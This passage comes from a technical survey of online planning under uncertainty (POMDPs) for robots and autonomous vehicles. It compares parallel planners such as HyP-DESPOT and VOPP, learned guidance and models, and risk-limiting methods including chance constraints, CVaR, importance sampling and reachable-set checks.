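Cai and colleagues measured HyP-DESPOT's speed-up over DESPOT by comparing the sizes of the trees they built in a given time. HyP-DESPOT's tree was 344 times as large in a navigation task with a partly unknown map and 297 times as large in a task with two cooperating rovers. In simulated driving through a crowd it was only 15 times as large, because there are over 10<sup>112</sup> possible observations and the scenarios soon scatter into different branches. The driving planner Vec-QMDP avoids this scattering by not branching on observations.

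Even a 344-fold speedup is not enough to search one more level of a full tree that grows 900-fold per level. The speedup helps more in practice because DESPOT builds only a small part of the tree and can use the extra speed to consider more scenarios.

Planning with more scenarios reduced collisions in the driving task. With a tenth of a second per plan, DESPOT could handle only 100 scenarios and had a collision rate of 0.18%. HyP-DESPOT used 1,000 and had a rate of 0.06%, but it also covered 20% less distance, so more cautious driving probably accounts for some of the improvement. A version that ran simulations on the GPU but searched with a single thread had a similar collision rate, 0.05%, and drove even more slowly.

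Cai and colleagues also ran HyP-DESPOT on a real vehicle among pedestrians on a campus plaza. The vehicle replanned about three times a second at a top speed of 1 metre per second, so it moved at most about 0.3 metres between plans. At 15 metres per second, it would travel about 4.5 metres in the same time.

### VOPP

Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, removed the need for coordination by changing the formula for the value. Their planner, VOPP, starts from a reference policy $\bar\pi$, which gives each action a probability. It can encode advice about the task or simply treat all actions alike. The Bellman equation takes the maximum of the action values $Q(b,a)$. VOPP's method replaces this with

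$$V(b) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log \sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid b)\, e^{\eta Q(b,a)}$$

The sum is the expected value of $e^{\eta Q}$ over actions drawn from the reference policy. The improved policy then chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\bar\pi(a \mid b)\,e^{\eta Q(b,a)}$, so better actions become more likely. A larger $\eta$ shifts more probability to the best action.

For example, suppose the vehicle at the junction must decide immediately, so going is worth −12 and the detour is worth 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and $\eta$ is 0.2. After one update, the probability of going is 8.3%, which is still far too high. VOPP then uses the improved policy as the next reference and repeats the update. The probability falls to 0.8% after two updates and 0.07% after three, so the policy approaches the true optimum.

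This change makes parallel search much simpler. A simulation draws its next action at random from the current policy, without waiting for the results of the others. VOPP stores the tree as tensors, which are large arrays of numbers, and processes all simulations together:

1. It draws tens of thousands of states from the current belief.
2. It draws an action for every simulation in one operation, and a second operation simulates all of those actions.
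3. It sorts the simulations by the observations they received, adds any new beliefs to the tree, and continues to the next level.
4. It then works back from the deepest level, updating all the beliefs on one level at a time.
5. It repeats the process with the search one level deeper until time runs out, and takes the action with the highest score at the root.

Planning runs entirely on the GPU, so no time goes into moving data between processors. The simulator must process many states at once, and continuous actions and observations must be reduced to fixed lists beforehand.

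Hoerger and colleagues ran VOPP with 50,000 parallel simulations on Cai and colleagues' navigation task and 60,000 on their two-rover task. The navigation task has 169 × 2<sup>124</sup> states because each of 124 map cells may or may not contain an obstacle. In the two-rover task, the rovers collect good rocks on a 20 by 20 grid, choosing among 625 joint actions. All planners ran on the same laptop, for 200 trials per setting.

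| Planner | Rovers, 0.05 s per step | Rovers, 1 s | Navigation, 0.05 s | Navigation, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOPP | 50.0 | 58.8 | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 19.2 | 47.9 | 5.2 | 9.3 |
| DESPOT | 17.8 | 20.9 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| POMCP | −9.7 | 6.7 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

With a twentieth of a second to plan, VOPP earned slightly more reward in both tasks than HyP-DESPOT did with a full second. The claim that VOPP is at least 20 times as efficient is based on this comparison. On the rover task, VOPP earned 31.1 with a hundredth of a second to plan, while DESPOT earned 27.9 with ten seconds. VOPP could still plan on a larger version of the task with 3,025 joint actions, where the other programs crashed.

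The table also shows that such comparisons depend heavily on the set-up. With one second per step, Cai and colleagues reported a far higher navigation reward for HyP-DESPOT than for DESPOT, but on this laptop the two planners' rewards were close.

In a third task, which is closer to everyday robotics, a robot crosses a hall with 300 people in it, some shy and some curious. It can see where people are but has to infer which kind each person is from whether they approach or retreat. It can also shout to make people back away, at a penalty. VOPP got the robot across in every trial. In a crowd of shy people, the robot drove straight at those in its way and bumped into nobody. When everyone was curious, it shouted about 12 times per crossing and still bumped into people 0.8 times on average.

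These results show that belief-space planning can be done within a tenth of a second on a laptop for some large problems, but they don't show this for road traffic. The three tasks have at most a few hundred possible observations each, and HyP-DESPOT's results on driving suggest that parallel planners gain much less when observations rarely repeat. The robot in the hall also had a full second to plan each one-metre move.

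### Long horizons and macro-actions

Faster simulation alone does not solve problems that require hundreds of steps. With 9 actions, there are about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> sequences of 30 steps. If the planner instead chooses among 9 macro-actions of ten steps each, there are only 9<sup>3</sup> = 729 sequences of that length.

However, the system cannot change course during a macro-action, whatever it observes. At the junction, the macro-action "look, look, go" is worth −14, because the vehicle goes even after two "occupied" readings. Deciding after each "look, look" macro-action still gives 4.47, the same as deciding after every look, because a lead of two can occur only after an even number of readings. A good macro-action therefore ends where the system may need to make a choice.

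Earlier planners used macro-actions that a designer wrote by hand or a network learned over hours of training. ROP-RAS3, a method by Liang and colleagues, generates them during planning. It draws a possible current state from the belief, then draws a useful target state, such as the goal or a landmark where the robot can fix its position. A conventional motion planner finds a collision-free path between the two states, and that path becomes a macro-action. This is practical because recent motion planners check many positions along a path at once and can find tens of thousands of paths per second.

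One version chooses targets according to the belief's entropy, so the planner mostly considers paths to landmarks when the robot is uncertain and paths to the goal when it is confident. Unlike an entropy bonus, this leaves the reward unchanged.

Most online planners struggle to plan more than about 15 steps ahead. Liang and colleagues report results for their planner, ROP-RAS3, on problems with up to 3,000 lookahead steps and 35 state dimensions, although their results table gives the longest planning horizon as 1,500. In a maze where the robot needs at least 100 steps to reach the goal and has to make detours to find its position, ROP-RAS3 succeeded in 90% of 30 runs. POMCP never did, even with the same macro-actions, and neither did two planners that had spent about three hours learning macro-actions.

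The hardest task requires a robot arm to clear objects from a crowded shelf, take a can from the back and put it in a reserved place. ROP-RAS3 succeeded in 70% of runs, compared with 10% for POMCP with the same macro-actions. Each plan took 8.9 seconds to compute, which is acceptable before an arm movement but too long for a car in traffic.

Much of this success depends on choosing good targets. In the shelf task, ROP-RAS3 succeeded in only 23% of runs when it chose targets without using the belief's entropy, even with three times as many simulations. In the maze, its success rate fell to 13% when it chose targets at random from the whole space.

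ROP-RAS3 also solves a slightly different problem from the original POMDP. Like VOPP, it starts from a reference policy, in this case the one that generates the paths. Its objective subtracts a penalty for departing from that policy:

$$\mathcal{V}(b) = \max_{\pi}\Big[R(b,\pi) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \bar\pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{V}(b')\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the reference policy's. VOPP removes the effect of the penalty by updating the reference repeatedly, but ROP-RAS3 does not, because that would take more computation. In the junction example, ROP-RAS3's optimum is the policy after a single update, which still chooses to go with probability 8.3%. An action that the reference policy never takes is never chosen, however valuable it is. Liang and colleagues prove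 that a simplified version of their planner converges, but to the optimum of the penalised problem.

### Networks that guide the search

Another way to meet a deadline is to learn before the system runs which parts of the tree are worth searching. Moss, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *BetaZero*, adapted the approach of the game-playing program AlphaZero to beliefs. One output of a neural network estimates the probability that each action is the best, and another estimates the value of a belief. The value estimate replaces rollouts, so the search can stop at a shallower depth. The action probabilities enter the rule for choosing what to try next:

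$$Q(b,a) + c\,P(b,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(b)}}{1+N(b,a)}$$

$P(b,a)$ is the network's probability for action $a$, and the visit counts $N$ work as in POMCP. After 100 simulations at a belief, an untried action with a probability of 50% gets a bonus of 5$c$, and one with a probability of 1% gets 0.1$c$. The search concentrates on actions with high probabilities but can still try the others.

To train the network, BetaZero runs its planner in many simulated episodes. It records the beliefs, the actions that the search favoured and the total reward that followed, then retrains the network on these records. The improved network guides the next round. Belief updates are slow, so each search is small and its visit counts are noisy. Moss and colleagues therefore train the network on a combination of visit counts and estimated values.

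The network receives only the mean and standard deviation of the particles. This summary can be misleading when a belief has two peaks, as with the robot that might be in either of two corridors. The search still uses all the particles, so it can correct the network's errors if it has time. BetaZero did better than established solvers on several tasks, and its successor, ConstrainedZero, also estimates the probability of failure.

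### Learned models inside the planner

All the planners above need a simulator, and it is difficult to write one that is both realistic and fast. *VOiLA* (Hoerger, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to replace the simulator inside VOPP. The training data are 50,000 steps recorded while a legged robot takes random actions in a detailed simulator. One network learns to generate the next state and another the next observation. A third learns how well an observation fits a state, which the particle filter needs to weight its particles.

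The first two start as diffusion models, which generate each sample by removing noise in many small steps. These models are accurate but too slow for planning, so Hoerger and colleagues train smaller networks to produce nearly the same samples in one step. The abstract describes a nearly thousandfold reduction in sampling time, but the paper's measurements show up to 105 times as many samples per second.

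In one test, a simulated four-legged robot must find its way past walls using a low-resolution camera. It does not know at the start which of five wall layouts it is in. VOiLA and two learned policies were each trained for about 100 minutes on data from only two of the layouts. One policy, RSAC-D, is a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from step to step. The other comes from DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and uses it to train the policy.

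| Wall layout | VOiLA | RSAC-D | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| 2 (in training) | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| 3 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 84% | 70% | 46% |
| 5 | 88% | 48% | 40% |

The way through is to the north in both training layouts but to the south in layout 3. The learned policies never succeeded there, while the planner computed the new route from its model. More training did not fix this. With over four times as much data, RSAC-D learned to cut corners more closely, which saved time in training but caused more collisions in layouts 4 and 5, where the gap is narrower.

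The comparison somewhat favours VOiLA, because its state includes all five layouts as possibilities, whereas the policies had encountered only two. VOiLA also took 1 second to choose each action, while the policies took 0.01 seconds. The robot carries out each command for two seconds, so the longer planning time was acceptable here.

The learned models also worked on a real four-legged robot, which had to find a jerry can behind one of two cardboard boxes whose positions were uncertain. The robot succeeded in all ten trials without further training, planning for 1.5 seconds per step.

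### Policies with an implicit belief

A recurrent policy like RSAC-D chooses actions without calculating a belief. At each step it updates its internal memory with the latest observation and uses that memory to pick an action. A transformer policy instead reads a window of past observations and actions directly. Either can learn to act well under uncertainty, as Christoffersen and colleagues' policy did by imitating belief-space plans.

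Some evidence suggests that such networks represent beliefs internally. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate action values in small problems where the exact belief could be computed. During training, the networks' memory came to share more information with the belief about facts relevant to the task, and less with the belief about irrelevant facts. Networks that shared more information with the belief also tended to earn more reward. Shai and colleagues (2024) found that a linear calculation could recover beliefs from the internal activity of transformers, though these were trained to predict sequences from a hidden process, not to choose actions.

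Both studies used problems small enough to have a known correct answer. For a network that drives from camera images, nobody can compute the exact belief to compare its memory against. Tan and Xu consider the memory of recurrent policies hard to analyse or interpret as beliefs. A network may also keep only the information that its training reward required, so its memory may lack a fact that becomes important later.

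Failures are harder to diagnose without an explicit belief. Suppose a vehicle enters the junction after one "clear" reading and crashes. If it kept an explicit belief, engineers could look up the probability it gave to "occupied". A probability of 4.2% would mean the filter was right and either the planner acted too soon or the vehicle was unlucky. Zero would mean the filter had dropped the possibility altogether. With a recurrent policy, engineers would have only the action and a list of numbers with no agreed meaning.

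Tan and Xu keep an explicit set of particles alongside a learned model. Their analysis divides the planner's loss into errors from the learned model, the particle filter, the sampled simulations and the QMDP values at the end of the search, so a designer can work out whether more data, more particles or a deeper search would help most. An explicit belief can still be wrong, as in the parked-van example, but engineers can compare it with what was really there.

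An explicit planner is also easier to adjust than a learned policy. If a designer raises the penalty for a collision, the planner uses the new penalty at its next decision. A learned policy was trained with the old penalty and usually needs retraining.

Training a policy can still require less computation overall. In the wall-layout test, the longest RSAC-D training run took 28,116 seconds, compared with 5,952 for VOiLA. The RSAC-D policy then saved 0.99 seconds on every decision, so it made up for the extra training after about 22,400 decisions, or roughly 12 hours of walking. The extra training is worthwhile for a fleet of robots in familiar surroundings, but not if the surroundings change often, since the same policy never reached the goal in layout 3.

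Learning does not guarantee a fast response either. The slowest systems in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* were large learned models, and further training did not speed them up. A small network can choose an action in a hundredth of a second, but a large one can take longer than an explicit belief-space search.

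## How can a planner keep the probability of failure below a limit?

The simplest way to make a planner more careful is to raise the penalty for failure. This lowers the risk, but the designer can't tell in advance what risk a given penalty will produce. Suppose the vehicle at the blind junction has time for at most two looks. It can look once and go if the reading is "clear", with a 3% chance of a collision, or require two "clear" readings, with a 0.45% chance. If a collision carries a penalty of $C$, the first policy is worth $5.8 - 0.03C$ and the second $4.07 - 0.0045C$, so the first is better whenever $C$ is below about 68. A penalty of 60 therefore leads to a 3% risk and a penalty of 70 to a 0.45% risk, and there is no penalty the designer could choose that leads to a risk of 1%.

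The risk also depends on rewards unrelated to collisions. With a collision penalty of 80, the vehicle requires two readings. If the penalty for each reading rises from 1 to 2, it goes back to requiring one, and the chance of a collision rises more than sixfold even though the collision penalty hasn't changed.

A limit on the probability itself avoids this. A 1% limit rules out the one-look policy and allows the two-reading policy, whatever the penalty for looking. If the vehicle has time for more looks, the limit also allows a policy of looking until one kind of reading outnumbers the other by two, which has a 0.60% chance of a collision.

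### Chance constraints

A chance constraint is a requirement that the probability of failure stay below a stated limit. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, define a chance-constrained POMDP by adding two things to the usual model: a set $\mathcal{F}$ of state-action pairs that count as failures, and a limit $\Delta$. The planner then solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi(b_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big[(s_t,a_t)\in\mathcal{F}\ \text{for some}\ t \mid b_0,\pi\big] \le \Delta$$

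The probability on the left is the policy's execution risk, the chance of at least one failure during the whole run. At the junction, the only pair in $\mathcal{F}$ is going when the junction is occupied. The limit replaces the collision penalty in the reward. Without that penalty, going at once is worth 8, more than any other policy, and only the limit rules it out.

The planner can calculate execution risk step by step, much as it calculates value. If an action fails immediately with probability $p$, and the rest of the run fails with probability $p'$ if the action succeeds, the total risk is $p + (1-p)p'$. To get $p'$, the planner averages the risk after each possible observation, weighted by that observation's probability. Under the two-reading policy, the risk is 0.63% after a first "clear" reading and zero after an "occupied" one. The first reading is "clear" 71% of the time, so the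 risk at the start is 0.71 × 0.63%, or 0.45%.

A chance constraint ignores severity, because a scraped bumper and a fatal crash both count as one failure. It also does not reward the planner for reducing the risk further below the limit. Without a penalty for failure, the vehicle would accept a 0.9% risk rather than take one extra look to reduce it to 0.1%. A designer can keep a penalty for failure in the reward and also set a limit.

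### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes severity into account. It is the average total reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(u)\,du$$

Here $q(u)$ is the reward that separates the worst fraction $u$ of outcomes from the rest. With a collision penalty of 100 and the penalties for looking included, the worst 5% of outcomes at the junction are:

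| Policy | Worst 5% of outcomes | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Look once, go on "clear" | 3% collide (−101), 2% take the detour (−1) | −61 |
| Go after two "clear" readings | 0.45% collide (−102), 4.55% take the detour (−2) | −11 |

CVaR does not limit how often failures happen. A vehicle that scraped the kerb on every trip, for a reward of −11 each time, would have the same CVaR as the two-reading policy. CVaR also excludes everything outside the worst 5%, including the benefit of crossing. A planner that maximised only CVaR would take the detour at once, because 0 is better than −11.

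Value at risk is a simpler measure that gives only the boundary $q(\alpha)$. For the one-look policy the 5% boundary is −1, which doesn't reflect collisions at all because they make up only 3% of outcomes. The value at risk of a total can also be worse than the sum of the separate values. If two vehicles at separate junctions each look once, the chance of at least one collision is 5.9%, and the value at risk of their total reward is −92, while their separate values sum to −2. With CVaR, the risk of a total is never worse than the sum of the separate risks. This property is part of what makes a risk measure "coherent", and Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, give it as a reason to prefer CVaR. They regard CVaR and chance constraints as complementary. A chance constraint suits states that a robot must not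 enter, while CVaR suits problems such as trading, where the concern is the size of a loss.

### How a limit changes the search

A tree search can store an estimate of failure probability beside each action's value and update both after every simulation. This adds little work per simulation, but rare failures require many more simulations. Estimating a 1% probability with a standard error one tenth as large takes about 9,900 independent runs. CVaR has a similar problem, because on average only one sample in 20 falls in a 5% tail. Pariente and Indelman use a standard bound in which the number of samples needed to limit how much the estimate understates the tail risk is proportional to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tail's probability.

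A limit on the whole run also makes the risk allowed in one branch of the tree depend on the risk taken in the others, so the planner can't solve each branch separately, as it can with the ordinary Bellman equation. After a "clear" reading at the junction, for example, the vehicle may accept a risk of up to 1.41% and still meet the 1% limit overall, because the "occupied" branch carries no risk.

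Dual methods deal with this by turning the limit back into a penalty, which they raise during the search when the estimated risk is above the limit and lower when it is below. At the junction with two looks, the penalty would settle near 68, where the vehicle switches between the one-look policy, with a 3% risk, and a policy with a 0.45% risk. Using the one-look policy on one trip in five would keep the average risk just under 1%, but any single plan might still have the 3% risk. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object that such methods guarantee the limit only once the search has converged, which takes infinite time.

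They also point out a mismatch between planning and acting. Suppose the limit is 0.5%, and the planner applies it only at the start of each plan. The two-reading policy passes, with a risk of 0.45%. After two "clear" readings, however, the probability that the junction is occupied is still 0.77%. When the vehicle replans with a fresh 0.5% limit, it looks again instead of going, so the first plan was based on behaviour that the vehicle would not carry out.

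### ConstrainedZero

ConstrainedZero extends the neural network that guides BetaZero's search with a third output, which estimates the probability of failure from a given belief. The training data come from simulated runs, and if a run fails, every belief before the failure counts as an example of failure. The search uses this estimate for the risk beyond the edge of the tree.

The search chooses only among actions whose estimated risk is within a threshold. Sometimes no action qualifies, so the threshold $\Delta(b)$ starts at the target $\Delta$ and adapts at each belief. When an action's estimated risk is above the current threshold, the threshold rises by $\eta(1-\Delta)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. Otherwise it falls by $\eta\Delta$. With a 1% target, one rise is as large as 99 falls. The planner keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest risks it has found at that belief, so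 at least one action always qualifies. The threshold it applies is never stricter than the target but may be looser, so the target is not a hard limit.

Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three problems. In LightDark, failure means stopping more than one unit from the origin. In a simplified version of the ACAS X aircraft problem, failure means that two aircraft are within 50 metres of each other in altitude when their paths meet. In the third problem, an operator injects carbon dioxide underground, and any leak is a failure. The target failure probability was 1% for the first two problems and 5% for the third.

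| Version | LightDark: failures, reward | Aircraft: failures, reward | Carbon storage: failures, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1%, 13.07 | 0%, −0.74 | 5%, 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 66%, 27.47 | 3%, −1.00 | 69%, 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 1%, 1.86 | 32%, 0.00 | 100%, 6.87 |
| Network's policy without search | 1%, 12.88 | 0%, −0.86 | 6%, 2.45 |

Surprisingly, the planner with a fixed threshold failed far more often than the one that could loosen it. The likely reason is that the scoring rule multiplies the score of every action above the threshold by zero, so when all actions are above it, they tie and the safer ones no longer rank higher.

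On LightDark, ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of reward and safety than BetaZero did with any of the penalties that Moss and colleagues tried, from 10 to 1,000. It also needed no trial and error to choose a penalty. But it may need more computing than existing solvers, because it trains a network on many simulated searches.

Each figure comes from only 100 runs, which is too few to confirm a 1% limit. A planner with a true failure rate of 3% would get through 100 runs without a failure about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a planner needs about 300 runs without a failure. Zhitnikov and Indelman note that the network's error on real data is unknown because it learns from simulated data.

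### Removing unsafe actions from the tree

Zhitnikov and Indelman's method is designed to keep the plan safe no matter when the search stops. It requires every belief in the tree to be safe with probability at least $\delta$. As soon as a simulation reaches a belief that fails this test, the planner deletes the action that led to it.

When the planner deletes a dangerous action, it also corrects the average rewards higher up in the tree. Suppose 60 simulations below some belief used a safe action and averaged a reward of 5, while 40 used a dangerous one and averaged 9. The belief's average is 6.6, which overstates the reward a vehicle can expect if it takes only the safe action. Deleting the dangerous action and correcting the average lowers it to 5. Search methods that leave dangerous actions in the tree keep the inflated average and may therefore choose a worse first action.

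The planner tests each belief twice, before and after the simulated observation. The probability of safety before an observation is the average of the probabilities after each possible observation. If that average is 90% and the requirement is 95%, at least one observation must lead to an unsafe belief, even if the search hasn't sampled that observation yet. The test before the observation helps most when the search tree is small. In Zhitnikov and Indelman's simulations, the method chose much safer actions than a dual method after a few passes through the tree, and it earned more reward.

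The guarantee covers only the tree built so far, and it applies to each step rather than the whole run. With $\delta = 0.99$ at the junction, the vehicle may go after two "clear" readings, when the risk is 0.77%, but not after one, when it is 4.2%. But a robot that accepts a 1% risk at each of 50 steps could have a total risk of almost 40%.

The method also needs a motion model with bounded errors. The usual Gaussian noise allows arbitrarily large movements, though with tiny probabilities. Given enough time, the search would sample a disastrous movement for every action and delete every action. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore cut off the tails of the distribution, reasoning that a robot can't move arbitrarily far in one step.

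### Planners that optimise CVaR

Planning for the CVaR of the total reward is difficult because the planner has to track the whole distribution of rewards, not just the average. Two papers from 2026 instead apply CVaR to one step at a time.

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, replace the average over future beliefs in the Bellman equation with a CVaR. In terms of rewards, the value of an action becomes

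$$Q(b,a) = R(b,a) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V(b')\big]$$

This makes the planner pessimistic about what it will observe. At the junction, an "occupied" reading has a probability of 29%, so with $\alpha = 5\%$ it fills the entire worst 5% of outcomes. The planner treats that reading as certain, so it gains nothing by looking and takes the detour. The vehicle looks only when $\alpha$ is above about 36%.

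The iterated-CVaR planner still uses an ordinary average for the immediate reward, however. If the vehicle arrives with a 4.2% probability that the junction is occupied, going has an average reward of 5.35, and this planner goes at once, while the ordinary planner would look again. The risk-averse planner accepts a larger risk here because it is pessimistic about the next reading but not about the current state.

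*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies CVaR to the immediate reward and averages over the future as usual. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the planner scores going at −83 when the probability that the junction is occupied is 4.2%, at −7 when it is 0.77%, and at +7 when it is 0.14%. The vehicle therefore keeps looking until "clear" readings outnumber "occupied" ones by four. Its chance of a collision is about 0.02%, compared with 0.60% for the ordinary best policy, but it looks almost five times on average, and the average reward falls from 4.47 to 2.8.

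Any planner that works on whole beliefs can use the per-step version after a change to its reward calculation, but iterated CVaR needs a redesigned search. A planner can update an average from each new result alone, but a CVaR depends on the whole set of results, so the search recalculates it from all the beliefs that follow an action. The search also follows every simulation to full depth instead of using rollouts.

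The two methods have very different guarantees. For iterated CVaR, the bound on the estimation error contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}\frac{D-k}{\alpha^k}$$

where $D$ is the number of steps ahead. With three steps, this is 6 for $\alpha = 1$ and about 389 for $\alpha = 0.1$, and it grows roughly tenfold with each further step. The simpler planner for which Pariente and Indelman prove the bound also takes time exponential in the horizon. For the per-step version, the error from sampling future beliefs does not depend on $\alpha$ at all. The error from using particles does, but $1/\alpha$ multiplies it only once. Even so, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten steps, the particle guarantee requires at least 7,900 particles in the most favourable case. The experiments used 200.

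Pariente and Indelman compared the methods over 500 runs per setting, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and four seconds of planning per step. The table shows the versions based on POMCPOW. The danger figures are average collisions per run, except in Laser Tag, where they are steps spent in dangerous areas.

| Planner | LightDark | Laser Tag | Pac-Man | Pushing task | Pushing task: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
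| Ordinary | 2.28 | 4.03 | 0.90 | 2.79 | 64% |
| Iterated CVaR | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 2.18 | 71% |
| Per-step CVaR | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 1.66 | 33% |

Both methods reduced danger in all four tasks. The Laser Tag result is partly due to the test's design. Its dangerous areas give a reward of +10 nine times in ten and −90 otherwise, which averages to zero, so an ordinary planner isn't steered away from them. In the pushing task, the robot has to push an object close to an obstacle to reach the goal, and the per-step planner often abandoned the task or took a detour. Iterated CVaR did well here despite its weak guarantee. With PFT-DPW as the base planner, however, it increased collisions in the pushing task from 2.83 to 3.60 per run.

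Neither method sets a limit on the probability of failure. A designer who chooses $\alpha = 0.1$ still has to measure how often the system fails, just as a designer who uses a penalty does. Applying CVaR at each step may also underestimate the risk of the whole run when losses tend to occur together.

### Hazards that the samples miss

All these planners estimate risk from samples, which may not include a rare hazard. A set of 64 scenarios misses a 1% event 53% of the time and a 0.1% event 94% of the time. If the hazard is missing, its estimated probability is zero, so every action satisfies the limit and penalizing the hazard has no effect, however large the penalty. If exactly one scenario contains it, the estimate is 1.6%. 64 scenarios are therefore too few to determine whether a risk is just above or just below 1%. *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and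 Kochenderfer, 2017) describes problems with rare, very large penalties as especially hard for sampling-based methods such as Monte Carlo tree search.

Importance sampling, the reweighting that lets a planner reuse old simulations, also helps. The planner samples the hazard more often than it really occurs and gives those samples less weight to compensate. Suppose a hazard has a probability of 0.1% and the planner samples it half the time. About 32 of its 64 scenarios then contain the hazard, and each of those gets a weight of 0.1 / 50 = 0.002. The estimated probability is 0.1% on average, with a standard error of about 0.0125 percentage points. Ordinary sampling would need about 64,000 scenarios to be as accurate.

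Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, built this into DESPOT. The best sampling distribution for a given policy is proportional to

$$b(s)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[v \mid s]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v \mid s)}$$

where $v$ is the total reward from state $s$. States therefore get extra samples if their rewards are large in either direction or vary widely. The planner learns these quantities beforehand. It runs ordinary DESPOT in 50,000 simulations, groups the states by a few features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and records the mean and variance of the reward in each group.

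One test was a version of the tiger problem in which the tiger is behind the right-hand door only 1% of the time, but opening that door when the tiger is there has a penalty of 10,000. The learned distribution put the tiger there in 60% of samples. The new planner came close to the best possible reward with 32 scenarios, while ordinary DESPOT did not do so with 500. In a mine-clearing task with about 10<sup>49</sup> states, importance sampling raised the average reward from −11.1 to about −3.5, mainly because the robot set off fewer mines. Importance sampling made little difference on RockSample, which has no rare disasters.

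Luo and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so it depends heavily on the sampling distribution. An important event gets a large weight if the planner samples it less often than it really occurs. The training simulations can also miss a hazard. An event that occurs on average once in 100,000 runs has a 61% chance of not appearing in 50,000. A designer who knows about such an event can increase its share of the samples by hand.

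### Hazards that the model leaves out

Importance sampling cannot help with a hazard that has zero probability in the model. Bayes' rule can only rescale a predicted probability, so a probability of zero stays at zero no matter how many readings the vehicle takes. If the vehicle instead starts with a one-in-a-million probability that the junction is occupied, that probability rises to about 50% once "occupied" readings outnumber "clear" ones by eight.

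A wrong probability therefore differs from a missing state, because the vehicle can often correct a poor starting belief by looking, though some of the error remains. If junctions are occupied 40% of the time, not the assumed 20%, the policy of looking until one reading outnumbers the other by two has a 1.2% chance of a collision instead of 0.60%. The planner would then report that the policy meets a 1% limit when the true risk is above it.

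Errors in the sensor model are harder to correct, because the vehicle relies on that model to interpret its readings. If the sensor is right 75% of the time instead of 85%, the same policy has a 2% chance of a collision. Extra readings help, but the vehicle stops taking them too early because it overestimates how informative each one is. Designers can measure the sensor's accuracy in tests, or use an interval model, with which the planner assumes the worst probability in a range.

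Omitting a state from the model can be dangerous even if all the stated probabilities are right. Suppose that 1% of junctions have an unlit cyclist whom the sensor cannot detect, and that the model contains only "clear" and "occupied by a car". The readings at these junctions are the same as at an empty one, so the vehicle goes 97% of the time. This raises the collision rate by almost one percentage point, to about 1.6%. Waiting for a lead of four instead of two prevents nearly all the collisions with cars but almost none with cyclists.

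If the readings are very unlikely under every state in the model, the system can treat this as a warning that a state may be missing and stop relying on its plan. The unlit cyclist produces no such warning, because the readings look normal. A designer who knows that unlit cyclists exist can add them to the model, and the planner will then include them in its estimate of the risk. Further readings from the same sensor still won't reveal them, so if that risk is above the limit, the vehicle has to take the detour or use another sensor.

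Designers sometimes set a probability to zero on purpose. Zhitnikov and Indelman's method requires this for movements above some large bound, which is reasonable if the bound is physical. But if the designer takes the bound from tests on dry roads, the model may rule out a skid on ice. The planner would then certify a plan as safe without having simulated the skid.

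## Can a worst-case check replace reasoning about probabilities?

A worst-case check tests whether a collision is possible, regardless of how likely it is. A fast planner, which may not maintain a belief, proposes a plan, and a separate check either approves it or substitutes a manoeuvre known to be safe. Errors in probability estimates can't affect the check because it doesn't use any. This works well if the sensors can rule hazards out and the vehicle can always stop safely. If the sensors leave some doubt, the check must either reject useful actions or disregard some possible hazards.

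### Reachable sets and fallback manoeuvres

A reachable set contains all the states that another road user or the system itself could reach within a given time. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, define the forward reachable set from a set of starting states $X_0$ over a time $T$ as

$$\mathrm{FRS}(T, X_0) = \{\,\phi(t, x_0, u) : x_0 \in X_0,\ u \text{ allowed},\ 0 \le t \le T\,\}$$

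where $\phi(t, x_0, u)$ is the state at time $t$ after starting from $x_0$ under the controls $u$.

A set of possible states can take far less computation to update than a belief. Suppose a hidden car is 30 to 60 metres from a junction and approaches at 0 to 20 metres per second. One second later it is 10 to 60 metres away, and computing that range takes one multiplication and one subtraction. A belief over 60 one-metre cells and 20 speeds covers 1,200 states, and a general Bayes update can take 1,200<sup>2</sup>, or 1.44 million, multiplications. The set also needs no probabilities, which are hard to estimate for hidden cars.

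In two dimensions the exact set can have an awkward shape, so planners enclose it in a simpler one. This is safe because the larger set still includes every possible state and adds only impossible ones. A particle approximation can be unsafe because it may omit a possible state.

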